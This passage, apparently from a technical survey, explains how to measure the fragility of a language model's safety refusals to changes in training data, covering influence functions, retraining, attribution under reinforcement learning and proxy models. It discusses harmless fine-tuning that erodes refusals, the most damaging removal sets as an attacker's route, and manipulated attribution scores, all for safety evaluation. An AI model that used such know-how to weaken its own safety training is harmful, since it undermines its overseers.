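Changing the training data can damage a model in general, and a safety judge may misclassify the damaged output as harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. After training on it, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often answered harmful requests with a single character, and the judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. For the most accurate version of each model, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the 4B model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for an 8B model.

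They recommend always measuring the *perplexity* of the answers, which is how improbable the text is under another language model's predictions. Incoherent text tends to have high perplexity. A developer should also read some of the answers and test the model on ordinary tasks.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a damaged model can look safer. According to Matlin and colleagues, dropping half of the pretraining documents in the IF-Guide experiments reduced toxicity by 33%, but worsened perplexity by 21% and performance on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, by 13%.

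The most informative report gives the change in safety and the change in other skills for the same models. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, then compared the rise in attack success rate with the decline in answering science questions (SciQ) and in a news task (MUSE-News). Both skills declined, but much less than safety did.

The choice of harmful requests can even reverse the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and found that it became less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of requests from BeaverTails. A developer should choose the test set before seeing the results, or report results on several.

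### Seeds, damaging sets and retraining

Training noise can hide a small effect, so the report should give the number of seeds, the standard deviation across them, and the share of runs that crossed the safety limit.

The metric should also report, for each size of change, the effect of the most damaging set found and the effect of random sets of the same size. The random sets show the likely effect of accidental data loss, while the most damaging set is closer to what an attacker could do. The two effects can differ enormously, as they did for the votes on Chatbot Arena. The size of any set that crosses the limit is an upper bound on the breakdown point.

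Finally, the developer has to retrain without the chosen set, because influence scores can be wrong in size and even in sign. Good agreement on random subsets can't replace this test, even after correcting the LDS for noise. Matlin and colleagues point out that a successful change to the data still leaves open whether the reason for making it was right and whether it would work elsewhere.

### Influence that changes during training

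A single score per example assumes that the example has the same kind of effect throughout training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, showed that this effect can change. They trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" improved the network's predictions for "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made its predictions for "sparrow" worse.

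Retraining without the dog gave the same pattern. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out single examples for short periods only, and the loss changed most when an example was left out while its estimated influence was at its peak.

They measured influence at each checkpoint by sampling many slightly different models near it. The influence of $z_i$ on a measurement $m$ is then

$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(w, z_i),\, m(w)\big),$$

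taken over the sampled weights $w$. If the sampled models that fit a refusal example better also refuse more often, the score is positive. This version needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't require training to have converged.

The formula also explains why influence can peak. Suppose the samples fall into two groups, $U$ and $V$, with a share $\pi$ in $U$. The difference between the groups adds

$$-\pi(1-\pi)\,(\ell_U - \ell_V)(m_U - m_V)$$

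to the score, where the subscripts mark group averages. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the samples are evenly split and 0.0099 when 1% are in $U$. So if a model is halfway through learning to refuse, this part of an example's influence can be about 25 times as large as it is near the end of the change.

In Pythia language models, Lee and colleagues found that the influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign during training. They have not shown the same for refusals, and their theory treats training as Bayesian learning, whose link to stochastic gradient descent remains unproven. But experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest that timing matters for fine-tuning too. Rewriting examples that supposedly supported abstention often had a large early effect that later faded, while rewriting examples that supposedly weakened it could have an effect that appeared gradually and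 kept growing. A developer who stopped training early might therefore conclude that the first set mattered more, when longer training might have led to the opposite conclusion.

Adding up an example's effects over all of training, as MAGIC does, correctly estimates the effect of deleting it from the whole run. Lee and colleagues warn that opposing effects can cancel in the total. Suppose an example raises the refusal rate by 0.3 points on the first pass through the data and lowers it by 0.3 points on the second. Deleting it from both passes leaves the rate unchanged, but skipping it only on the second raises the rate by 0.3 points. A fragility report should therefore specify when in training the change applied and at which checkpoint the developer measured its effect.

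### When the model generates its own training data

In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the dataset exists before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates answers during training and learns from them and their rewards. Removing an early answer changes the model slightly, so it generates different answers from then on.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions that have the same answer for fixed data. *Replay* asks how the final model would change if it skipped one update but then trained on the same later data as before. *Intervention* lets the changed model generate new data. Write $c$ for a possible sequence of later data, $F(c)$ for the final measurement after it, and $\dot{Q}(c)$ for the rate at which its probability changes with the example's weight. Rege proves that

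$$I^{\text{intervention}} = \mathbb{E}\big[I^{\text{replay}}\big] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c).$$

Influence scores that treat the recorded data as fixed leave out the sum.

The two answers can have opposite signs. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful test requests. Training on one early answer lowers this to 68%, but also raises the chance that the model gives a harmful answer in the next round from 10% to 30%. If the model gives that harmful answer, a grader penalises it and the refusal rate rises by 20 points.

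| | With the early answer | Without it | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, no harmful answer in the next round | 68% | 70% | +2 points |
| Intervention, averaged over the next round | 68 + 0.3 × 20 = 74% | 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 72% | −2 points |

Replay makes the early answer look harmful because it ignores the correction that answer led to. Rege proves that such reversals occur in a two-round problem with two possible actions.

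More replays don't solve the problem, because they don't show how later data would respond to a changed model. Rege constructs environments in which every possible replay gives the same result, with the same original probability, but the effects of intervention differ.

The effect can be recovered from logs if the model influences later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. Training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed grader would meet these conditions. The method is to weight each recorded sequence by how much more or less likely the changed model would have been to produce it. The resulting estimate could be very noisy in a long run. If each of 1,000 later answers becomes 1% more likely, their joint weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

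Replay is a good approximation when the learning rate is small and no choice is close to certain, because its error then shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The second condition is a problem when measuring safety, because a well-trained model refuses some requests almost every time.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tried existing attribution methods on a small Qwen model trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above their group's average. The planted behaviour was replying to one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier set-up, removing the answers that had earned a bonus for this behaviour reduced it by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect.

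The attribution scores were much less clear. Ranking training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, worked about as well as the targeted methods. Both found the rewarded answers at about four times the rate expected by chance, mainly because they identified the steps in which the model had learned anything at all. When Nautiyal scored separate answers and controlled for fluency, the AUC for one model was 0.624 on one batch of generated text and 0.526 on another (0.5 is chance). The behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts on three seeds with identical settings. For reinforcement learning, a report therefore needs several batches of generated text as well as several seeds.

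### Scores that someone can manipulate

A developer might use a fragility score to persuade a regulator or a customer, and a data supplier might earn more if its examples appear valuable, so both have a reason to influence the score. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, found that an adversary can alter influence-based attributions as intended by making small changes to a model. They showed this for logistic regression on image features and tabular data, not for language models. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), research on attribution rarely considers participants who manipulate scores while keeping a model useful.

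An auditor should therefore not accept influence scores computed on weights that the audited party supplied without checking where those weights came from. The auditor could check by repeating the training from the stated data and settings, and could then directly measure the effect of removing examples. This approach still depends on an honest record of the training data.

### Small models as stand-ins

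Retraining a large model twenty times can be too expensive, so developers often test data on a smaller *proxy model* instead. There is fairly good evidence that results for average loss carry over to the larger model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different data distributions. The losses of 57-million-parameter models closely tracked those of 760-million-parameter models, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. With proxies that used 370 times less compute, the match was poor on two of six tests.

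Khaddaj and colleagues also computed attribution scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies a thousand times smaller, though 0.21 is already low. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) likewise reports that proxies with an architecture similar to the target model's remain effective when they differ from it in size.

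On some of their tests, the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked the large model's. A developer might therefore be able to use a small model that almost never refuses to find which data make refusals more likely, by measuring the log-probability of a refusal instead of counting refusals. These experiments did not test refusals.

Architecture seems to matter more than size. In *SPICE* (2026), fine-tuning 70-billion-parameter models on data selected using small models from the same family worked as well as using the full dataset or better, but data selected using Llama2-7B worked poorly for Qwen2-7B. Rankings of which bad advice is most harmful also differ between models, even within the same family.

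Other experiments show clear losses from using a proxy. In *BLADE* (2026), Llama2-7B averaged 37.2% accuracy when a 1.1-billion-parameter model chose its training data, compared with 32.3% on random data and 43.8% when it chose its own. The proxy's selection produced less than half the gain over random data that Llama2-7B's own selection did.

Training data that work better for a small model can work worse for a large one. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained models on mathematical solutions to which the models already assigned either high or low probability. After five passes, the high-probability solutions were better for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on nine of ten tests, with one tie, while the low-probability solutions were better for an 8-billion-parameter model on nine of ten. After one pass, the high-probability solutions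 had been better on nearly every test at every size, so a short trial run on the large model would also have favored the wrong data.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better on the same small model. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on training loss $\ell$ changes the validation loss $\ell_{\text{val}}$ by about

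$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}^\top \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^\top H_{\text{val}} \nabla \ell,$$

where $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The second term can outweigh the first at ordinary learning rates. Training the proxy at a tiny learning rate makes it negligible, and this raised the rank correlation with larger, carefully tuned models to above 0.95 across 23 datasets.

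This fix may not work for measuring fragility. Harmless fine-tuning can damage refusals through curvature, and the tiny learning rate suppresses such effects and would also understate the size of the damage. A proxy is therefore a reasonable way to choose which sets of examples to test, but the developer has to measure their effect on the model that will be released.

### A worked report

In an invented case, a developer trains a model with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs. The unsafe rate averages 1% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and the safety limit is 5%. Influence scores predict that removing the 400 most protective pairs would add 3.9 points, bringing the rate to 4.9%, just under the limit.

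The developer then trains ten models on all the data and ten without the 400 pairs, using new seeds. The average difference is 2.6 points, with a standard error of $0.8\sqrt{2/10} \approx 0.36$, so the 95% interval is about 1.9 to 3.3 points.

The developer may report that removing these 400 pairs, 2% of the dataset, raised the average unsafe rate by 2.6 points to about 3.6%. The report should add that the influence estimate had the correct sign but was 50% too high, and that the true effect is unlikely to be as large as predicted. The interval covers training noise but not the choice of test requests, so a different set could give a different result.

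Several tempting statements would go beyond the evidence.

- *"The breakdown point is above 2%."* Some other set of 400 pairs might do more damage.
- *"It would take about 615 pairs to reach the limit."* This scales 400 pairs by $4/2.6$ and assumes that the next pairs matter as much as the first and that effects add up. The developer could find out by removing larger sets and retraining.
- *"Each pair lowers the unsafe rate by 0.0065 points."* That is only the average, and the effects may be very uneven.
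- *"These pairs protect the model more than others do."* This requires a third group of models, trained without 400 random pairs.
- *"The model became less safe but no less capable."* The developer has to check the coherence of the answers and the models' scores on ordinary tasks first.
- *"The model will stay within the limit without these pairs."* The average did, but a particular model might not.

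If unsafe rates were normally distributed around 3.6% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about 4% of models would exceed 5%. This figure is doubtful because a normal distribution with a mean of 1% and the same standard deviation would give about a tenth of the original models a negative unsafe rate, which is impossible. The developer could instead count the models above the limit, but ten runs are too few for much confidence. If none of the ten exceeded 5%, the true share could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

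The result also says nothing about rewriting the 400 pairs or about what a customer's fine-tuning would do.

### Four tools against the specification

The table compares the three formal tools with a direct stress test. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of test by fine-tuning the finished model on new data and counting its unsafe answers.

| Requirement | Stability bound | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function | Fine-tuning stress test |
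|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | Removes or replaces one example | Removes one example, or a set | Slightly reweights an example; removal is an extrapolation | Adds a chosen dataset after safety training |
| Sampled answers | No, usually covers a loss | Yes | No, needs a proxy | Yes |
| Capability control | No | Yes, on the same models | Only through a second proxy | Yes, on the same models |
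| Results over seeds | Can average over them in the proof | Yes, but small effects take thousands of runs | Yes, by averaging scores from several models | Yes, with short runs |
| Worst case | Covers every dataset, but is often too loose to use | Only the sets tested | Suggests sets to test | Only the datasets tested |
| Confirmation by retraining | Unnecessary if the assumptions hold | Built in | Needed | Built in |
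| Data the model generates itself | Needs a separate proof | Yes, if each run generates new data | Usually treats the data as fixed | Yes, if the test uses reinforcement learning |

Influence functions and retraining are most useful together, since the influence scores narrow down which sets of examples are worth removing and retraining measures the effect of removing them. A stress test measures how easily later training can undo refusals, but it does not show which safety examples the refusals depend on.

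A stress test is also the easiest of the four to run, since it takes only a short round of fine-tuning. But passing one test is weak evidence of robustness. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the same examples did far more damage with full training than with LoRA, so the metric should specify the training settings as well as the data.
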